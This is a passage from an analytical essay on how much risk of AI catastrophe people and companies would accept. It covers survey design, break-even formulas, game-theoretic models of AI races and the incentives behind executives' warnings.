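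The preference for chosen risks is partly rational. People who go skiing think the fun is worth the danger, and those who disagree don't go. A risk that a company imposes falls on people who gain a lot from the product, but also on people who gain nothing or never wanted it, so the level they would all tolerate is lower. People who choose a risk can also usually stop taking it.

A serious weakness of Starr's method is that people put up with many risks they do not find acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and respondents thought most were too dangerous as they stood. They would tolerate more risk for larger benefits, as Starr had said, but their tolerance also depended on how familiar a danger was and how much control they had over it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues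 were also unenthusiastic about basing AI limits on the risks people take in everyday life.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and a different group of colleagues went further, arguing that people accept options rather than risks in isolation. Each option has some risk, some benefits and some costs, and is acceptable only in comparison with the others available. So no single number can express the risk a society accepts. A driver who tolerates a dangerous road because it is the only way to work has not agreed that the road is safe enough, and would take a safer one if somebody built it.

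If they are right, a poll question about how much AI risk is acceptable has no definite answer unless it says what happens otherwise. Respondents would each assume their own alternative, and their answers could differ as much as Aaronson's and Yudkowsky's. Pollsters who ask whether the United States should slow down and perhaps fall behind China do name an alternative, but they leave people to guess how dangerous it is.

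### Very small probabilities

Many survey formats are too coarse to record the limits that Russell and others have proposed. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction "in the next decade or two" using a slider that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1 percent up to 100 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to answer either 0 or 1 percent, which is ten times their actual estimate.

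The same problem would be worse for a question about acceptable risk, because acceptable risks are often smaller than estimated ones. Russell's looser limit comes to about 1 in 5 million over twenty years. The smallest answer above zero on such a slider, 1%, is 50,000 times higher, so people who agree with him and people who refuse all risk would both answer zero.

A finer scale would help only if people could use it. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, although the first is a hundred times the second. Pollsters can offer comparisons, such as the chance of dying on a flight or in a year of driving, but the comparison influences the answer, because the same risk looks smaller next to driving than next to flying.

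### Wording and the benefit on offer

Asking about extinction at all can suggest that it is a serious possibility. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to a survey of AI researchers because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. In 2023, YouGov responded to a similar worry by redesigning a poll of US citizens. The new version asked respondents to rate AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked how concerned they were only if they had not called extinction by AI impossible. It also no longer began by asking about a pause in AI development, in case that had turned people against AI.

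Opinions about AI risk can also shift quickly. Among the 89 people in Kestin and Soares' audience at Harvard, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent after one talk. A sceptical speaker might have moved them the other way. The amount of risk people say they would accept may be just as unstable, since most have probably never thought about it.

The benefit offered in the question matters at least as much as the wording of the risk. Going by Jones's model, people should usually accept more risk when a poll promises longer lives than when it promises only wealth. The Australian question combined a climate change benefit with longer life, so if a respondent values only one of them, we can't tell from the answer which one made the risk worth taking.

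People may also reject the offer because they do not believe it. Only 23 percent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who doubts that those companies would share a cure, or be honest about the danger, may refuse a stated 1 percent risk because they expect the real risk to be larger and the reward smaller. They might accept the same risk from an institution they trusted.

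People can be enthusiastic about AI and still accept only a low risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority of Americans considered AI's benefits a good reason to develop AI with expert or superhuman abilities, and that a majority also considered its risks a good reason not to. Some respondents must have agreed with both. The poll did not ask them to weigh the benefits against the risks, which they would have to do to say how much risk they would accept.

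### People who will not trade

Some people refuse to accept any chance of extinction in exchange for benefits. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for things that people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who feels this way about humanity's survival will refuse a chance of extinction whether it is 1 percent or 1 in a trillion.

Recording their limit as zero would be misleading if they object to the decision itself rather than the size of the risk. They may think that no company has the right to bet other people's lives, which is also Coxon's complaint, and that a smaller bet would be just as wrong. A limit of zero would also be hard to meet, since humanity faces some risk of extinction with or without AI.

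Such refusals are still opinions about policy, so leaving them out would make the public look more tolerant of risk than it is. They also make the average a poor summary of the answers. If 40 percent of people say zero and the rest give answers between 1 in a million and 10 percent, the mean depends almost entirely on the few who would accept the most risk.

### Fear that does not change votes

People who say that AI is likely to end humanity rarely treat it as an urgent political issue. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not list AI among their two most important issues, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, almost the same as the 6 percent of all voters who did.

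According to Jain's headline, these voters "don't care", but they may not have meant what they said. People can agree in a survey that AI will probably end humanity without any consequences for themselves, and some may do so to express dislike of AI. Voters also choose issues by how soon they will feel the effects and whether a politician could do anything about them. A person who expects extinction in 200 years, or thinks that nobody can prevent it, could sensibly vote on the price of food. Jain's poll also came before the events of that summer, which may have made AI a priority for more people.

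The gap is a reason to be careful with stated limits, though it does not show whether they are too high or too low. People who say they would accept no risk might still vote for a government that promised cheap cures from AI, while others might agree to a 1 percent risk in an online survey but be horrified if a company announced it was taking one.

People's use of AI is even weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept. Someone who stopped using a chatbot would lose something useful and barely reduce the danger, so even a person who would accept no risk of catastrophe might keep using it. Starr's method works best when people can avoid a danger by giving up the benefit that comes with it, as skiers can, but no individual can avoid an AI catastrophe that way.

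### How to ask for a limit

Health economists already have a way of finding out how much risk people would take for a benefit. In a method called the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with an illness and having a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the patient finds it hard to choose, and that chance is the patient's limit. A version for AI might read:

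> Scientists can switch on a new AI system. If it works, doctors will be able to cure most major diseases within ten years, and everyone will get the treatments. If it fails, every human being will die within a year. If the scientists do not switch it on, medicine will go on improving at its present speed, and nobody else will build such a system. The chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. Should they switch it on?

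This question specifies the catastrophe, the period, the reward and the alternative. The interviewer would make the risk ten times larger after a yes and ten times smaller after a no. A more efficient method would be to start in the middle of the range and halve the remaining levels after each answer. With eight levels from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million, the interviewer could then find the highest risk a respondent accepts, or learn that they refuse them all, in at most four questions. Starting different people at different levels would show whether the first number affects the answer.

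The pollster would then ask anyone who refused every level of risk to explain why. Some would want a smaller risk, some would doubt the promised cures, and some would object to anyone making the decision. The pollster should report these groups separately, along with the median and the full range of answers.

Researchers could randomly assign respondents to slightly different versions of the question. One version might say that the system will make everyone richer but no healthier, and another that a foreign rival will switch on a more dangerous system if the scientists hold back. In a third, the public would approve the launch in a referendum, which would test whether consent raises the risk people accept as much as Starr's work suggests. A fourth could replace the death of everyone with a permanent loss of human control, to test whether people find that outcome more tolerable. Because many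 developers could wait, another version should offer the same cures ten years later at a tenth of the risk.

Respondents should also estimate the actual risk, as the national security specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether someone with a limit of 1 percent thinks AI companies have already exceeded it.

Before running the full survey, the pollster could test whether the stated odds affect people's answers. One group would see only a risk of 1 in 1,000 and another only a risk of 1 in 100,000. If about the same share of each group agreed to the launch, respondents would be reacting to the story rather than the odds, and the pollster should not publish a limit.

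## What do the figures reveal about values and incentives?

In the standard gamble, the highest risk of death a patient accepts shows how much the patient wants to be cured. A stated limit on AI risk can show how much better someone expects the future to be with AI, but only if they are choosing between having AI and not having it. The head of an AI company who expects rivals to carry on isn't making that choice, so a decision to keep building shows much less about what that person values.

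### From a limit to a value

Let *G* be the value of a good outcome with AI, *B* the value of the baseline in which nobody builds it, and *D* the value of a catastrophe. Going ahead at a risk of *p* has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* + *pD*. Setting this equal to *B* gives the break-even risk:

*p*\* = (*G* − *B*)/(*G* − *D*).

The formulas above for Aaronson's bargain, Jones's single launch and Bostrom's 97 percent are all this formula with *D* set to zero. A good outcome must then be worth 1/(1 − *p*\*) times the baseline, so anyone who names a limit on acceptable risk also implies a value for success.

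Rearranging the formula gives the loss from a catastrophe, *B* − *D*, as (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\* times the gain from success, *G* − *B*. This holds whether or not *D* is zero.

| Highest acceptable risk | Value of success, if the baseline is 1 and catastrophe is 0 | Loss from catastrophe, compared with gain from success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.00000001 | About 100 million times as large |
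| 1 percent | 1.01 | 99 times as large |
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 49 times as large |
| 25 percent | 1.33 | 3 times as large |
| 50 percent | 2 | Equal |
| 97 percent | 33 | About a thirtieth as large |

When the highest acceptable risk is near 100 percent, a small change in it implies a large change in the value placed on success. Bostrom's 97 percent is rounded from 1 − 40/1,400, which makes success worth 35 times the baseline. The rounded figure would make it worth about 33 times the baseline, and a limit of 99 percent would make it worth 100 times.

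### Where the inference fails

The calculation assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected value, and that they would be indifferent at the limit they name. It also depends on the baseline, which is what they think would happen without AI. Yudkowsky's 50 percent implies that success is worth at least twice the baseline. His baseline was almost certain death, so we can infer very little from this about how good he thinks a future with AI would be.

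Some people set their limits without weighing benefits. Russell based his looser limit on a comparison between extinction and a nuclear meltdown, so it doesn't show how much he expects AI to improve the future. If he had set it by weighing risks against benefits, it would imply that successful AI improves the future by only one part in 100 million, which he doesn't believe.

The formula also fails for people who would accept no risk. It implies that they think either that AI would bring no benefit (*G* equals *B*) or that a catastrophe would be infinitely bad. But someone who refuses any chance of extinction may fully expect AI to cure cancer. And if they thought extinction was infinitely bad, they should sacrifice everything else they care about to make it even slightly less likely, which hardly anyone does. More probably, they object to taking the gamble at all, an objection that *G*, *B*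 and *D* do not measure.

### What building at a 25 percent risk implies

Suppose the head of an AI company puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent and keeps building. According to the table, this person must value success at least a third more than a world without AI. That conclusion doesn't hold if rivals would build AI anyway.

In the earlier example, rivals were certain to go ahead and would run a 30 percent risk without the company. The expected value is 0.70*G* if the company stops and 0.75*G* if it builds. As long as success is better than catastrophe, building is better no matter how large *G* is, so the decision doesn't reveal how much the company's head values AI.

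The inference becomes partly valid again if rivals might also stop. If they have a 50 percent chance of going ahead without the company, success has to be worth at least 1.25 times the baseline to justify building. If the chance is above 83 percent, stopping leads to catastrophe more than 25 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25), so even someone who expects no benefit from AI should build it.

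Governments can reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. That reasoning depends on the rival really racing. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that China is racing and argue that the race isn't worth running. If they are right, American officials who accept a high risk to win are wrong to weigh it against losing a race to China.

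### A risk that neither company wants

When several developers reason like this, they can create a risk that none of them would choose. For example, two companies, Aster and Birch, might have leaders who value success at 1.2, a world without AI at 1 and catastrophe at 0. Their break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 percent. Aster's leaders think the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if only Aster builds AI, 30 percent if only Birch does, because Birch is less careful, and 25 percent if both do. The table shows the expected value of each case to Aster's leaders.

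| | Birch builds | Birch stops |
|---|---|---|
| Aster builds | 0.90 (25 percent risk) | 0.96 (20 percent risk) |
| Aster stops | 0.84 (30 percent risk) | 1 (no AI) |

Aster's leaders would prefer that both companies stop. But if they expect Birch to build, they should build too, because building is then worth 0.90 to them and stopping only 0.84. Birch's leaders hold the same beliefs about Aster, so they reach the same conclusion. The world ends up with a 25 percent risk, although everyone involved has a limit of 17 percent.

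The two companies can't both be right that the other is less careful. If the risk would in fact be 20 percent with either company working alone, each raises it by five percentage points when it joins the race, while believing that it lowers the risk by five.

This race is fragile because Aster's leaders would stop if they could be sure that Birch had stopped, since 1 is more than 0.96. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by building even when it knows that the other has stopped. Two sides in a stag hunt therefore mainly need a way to check on each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties for cheating.

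The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that competition between the United States and China, or between two AI companies, is probably a stag hunt. In its model, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when P(doom) rises above the break-even risk, with the baseline set to zero. An agreement to stop is then stable above a P(doom) of 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or above 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that trusts the other to stop doesn't fear losing.

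A private reward for winning can make trust insufficient to get both companies to stop. Suppose the first company to succeed gets an extra benefit worth 0.1 to its leaders. Building while Birch stops is then worth 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, to Aster's leaders, which is more than the 1 they would get if both stopped. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which Aster's leaders do better by building even if they trust Birch to stop.

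### How much risk competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which rivalry can make developers neglect safety even when they know the danger. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter called enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

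If the teams don't know how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. (When *μ* is larger than *en*, the risk is zero.) With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely, because a team that can live with its rival's success has no reason to gamble.

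If two bitter rivals both take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If they cut corners equally, each is still as likely to finish first, but its chance of a safe win falls to 25 percent, so neither benefits from the gamble. On the same assumptions, better information raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, whether the teams know only their own skill or everyone's.

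*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far competition could raise the risk of catastrophe above the level companies would choose together. In one scenario, three competing companies run a 25 percent risk. If they could agree on the pace that was best for all three, they would choose a risk of 3.8 percent. They would reach that level by cutting the share of their computing power used for capabilities research from half to less than 1 percent.

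Gan explains the gap by asking when a company should accept one more month of delay. Acting together, the companies should accept it if it reduces their cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company acting alone requires a reduction of at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of companies, *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value, and *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is *Nr* because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second is the reward for getting ahead. At a 25 percent risk, a company acting alone demands about seven times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the three companies would if they acted together.

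One company can't close much of this gap by itself. In Gan's main scenario, where racing carries a 75 percent risk, a common pace would reduce the risk to 6 percent. If only one company adopted that pace, the others would slow down somewhat and the risk would fall to 57 percent. This supports the executives who say stopping alone would achieve little.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan chooses a strength of competition that makes racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, so the model can't establish that competition is why they race. The 3.8 percent includes only the companies' own losses. Including everyone else's deaths would lower it, although including customers' gains from earlier AI could raise it.

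Competition can even lead companies to race for something they expect to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of companies passes a critical level, the companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a company that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

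Researchers disagree about whether extra competitors make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that they do, but in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), additional players become less reckless. Two competitors are enough to create the danger in Polborn's model, and the most reckless competitor alone determines whether a given level of activity can last. This fits Jason Wolfe's warning that competition rewards whoever will accept the most risk.

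In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A simplified game can't reproduce the stakes of a real AI race. But if people take more risk when they are losing, the level of risk we infer they accept from their behavior will depend on who is ahead.

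### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that companies won't become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. A developer who waits is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival, so the harm counts equally against waiting and going ahead, and only the prize for being first influences the decision.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader does better by pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate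 levels, either can happen, depending on what each company expects from the other. The companies in the model care only about profit, so they hold back only to protect future profits.

The two models reach different results because they differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the leader creates the danger and each company can see and respond to what the other does. In the more pessimistic model, somebody else will deploy a dangerous AI anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find that pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would make capabilities harder to hide.

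The pessimistic model also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 are evidence against this, but Anthropic's were mostly brief, so smaller disasters may still not lead to larger slowdowns.

### Who gains and who loses

Even if AI companies acted together, they might accept more risk than everyone else would want. The usual reason, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that a product's maker has too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties. Extinction would harm the maker too, but no more than anyone else, and the maker may have far more to gain.

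The break-even formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that success would make a founder's life three times as good, through wealth, fame and extra years, and would make most people's lives 10 percent better. If both would lose everything in a catastrophe, the highest risk worth accepting out of self-interest is 67 percent for the founder and 9 percent for most people. The founder could therefore be honest about the danger and still want to take a risk that most people would reject.

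Money probably explains less of this than it seems to. If Jones is right that extra wealth improves people's welfare less and less, a billionaire has little to gain from becoming richer and should be more cautious than a poor person. A place in history or a much longer life could matter far more. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly might let an individual decision-maker live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. The post's author thought few government officials consider this, but the heads of AI companies might.

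Binder's launch rule uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes, but a selfish person would use their own yearly chance of dying instead. In the earlier example, where safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, humanity should launch once the risk falls to just under 1 percent. A selfish person with a 1 percent chance of dying each year, typical at about age 60 in rich countries, would launch at about 9 percent.

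Binder concludes from this that sharing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. Suppose the risk is 15 percent and a new technique cuts it to 8 percent. The selfish person, who would otherwise have waited about five years, now launches immediately, so governments lose five years in which they could have intervened. If they would have done nothing, the technique still helps a little, because the launch carries an 8 percent risk instead of the 9 percent it would have carried after the wait.

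Investors have their own incentives. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), which noted that investors can buy a share of the gains but nobody can pay to escape the harm. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid, even if an AI does more damage than the company is worth. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, has named commercial pressure as one reason developers who fear extinction keep building AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

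Making companies pay for the harm they cause would bring their limits on risk closer to the public's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends this, along with sharing the winner's prize so that companies have less reason to hurry. Liability works best when courts still function after a disaster and the company can afford to pay. Prize-sharing doesn't have this weakness, because companies would agree to it beforehand.

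*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that private incentives can lead companies either to rush to deploy AI or to wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. Which they do depends largely on how valuable it is to be first, and AI companies evidently think it is very valuable.

### Do the warnings serve other purposes?

An executive who says that AI might kill everyone also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. According to Axios, critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. Warnings might also help a company recruit researchers who want to work on safety, or persuade governments to pass laws that suit it.

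AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction distracts governments from harm that AI is already doing. It notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the words of an open letter about extinction. This shows that the warnings changed what politicians talked about, but not that distraction was the aim. Politicians would also have started talking about extinction if they had found the warnings convincing.

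Calls for regulation are similarly ambiguous. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics say government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Bueno de Mesquita suggests another reason companies may want rules, which is to avoid having to cut corners to keep up. This motive is self-interested but sincere, and one would expect Aster and Birch to have it.

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back its Mythos model divided observers in the same way. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin's view that the decision was costly because the model could have earned the company enormous sums. It replies that Anthropic may have been building excitement before its share sale about a model that was not ready. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave up revenue or would have delayed the release anyway.

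The most formal warning so far came in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, where the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is weak evidence of what the company believes, since the law requires companies to disclose risks and lawyers have an incentive to list too many. But the prospectus did contain some salesmanship, as Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

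The best evidence that the fear is real comes from people who gave something up to express it. Fortune (2026) lists several, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Neither was promoting an employer's product. Some executives' fears also predate their companies. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

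Commercial interests can also push people to play the danger down. By late 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, Altman was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed fears of an AI takeover, though Meta would gain as much as any company from investors' excitement about AI. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, more executives would presumably talk about it.

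Motives also affect which figures people publish. Giving a P(doom) of 25 percent does not commit an executive to any action, and it can make them seem candid. If the same executive named 5 percent as the highest acceptable risk, employees, journalists and courts could ask why the company had not stopped. This may be one reason why executives have offered many estimates of the risk but no limit on how much they would accept.

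### When survival is not enough

So far the good outcome has had a single value, but some futures in which humanity survives would be much better than others. People might abolish poverty and disease and still miss out on most of the possible value, for example by settling into permanent injustice. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive but probably won't achieve most of that value may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to improve the odds of achieving it.

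Suppose that there are two ways to develop AI. The cautious path has a 1 percent risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10 percent chance of a near-best future. The risky path has a 5 percent risk of extinction and a 20 percent chance of a near-best future if humanity survives. Let a near-best future be worth 1, extinction 0 and an ordinary future *v*. The expected values are

cautious path: 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9*v*)

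risky path: 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8*v*).

The risky and cautious paths score equally when an ordinary future is worth about 69 percent of the best. Below that, the risky path scores higher (0.27 to 0.19 if an ordinary future is worth a tenth of the best), and above it the cautious path does (0.90 to 0.87 at nine-tenths).

A person's limit also depends heavily on how much they value ordinary futures. To double the chance of a near-best future from 10 to 20 percent, someone who values an ordinary future at a tenth of the best should accept an extinction risk of up to 33 percent, while someone who values it at nine-tenths should accept only about 2 percent. Their limits could differ this much even if they agreed on every probability and were equally opposed to extinction.

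They should also want different things from AI developers. At one-tenth, raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point on the cautious path is worth almost five times as much as removing the 1 percent extinction risk. At nine-tenths, removing the risk is worth about nine times as much as the extra point.

The example assumes that the risky path leads to better futures, but the opposite may be true. Amodei has said that a slowdown would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and a society that has thought about its future seems more likely to reach a good one. In that case, the slower path might be both safer and more likely to lead to a near-best future.

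There is another reason to distrust anyone who uses this argument to justify a gamble. People disagree about which futures are best, and those who are sure that only their own values lead to a near-best one will put a low value on every future that others control. Armstrong and his co-authors called this attitude enmity, and in their model it makes developers take more risk. The commenter who raised the prospect of living for ever was more generous, and thought that most people in charge of a superintelligence would eventually produce a very good future. Someone who believes that has much less reason to risk extinction to be the one in charge.
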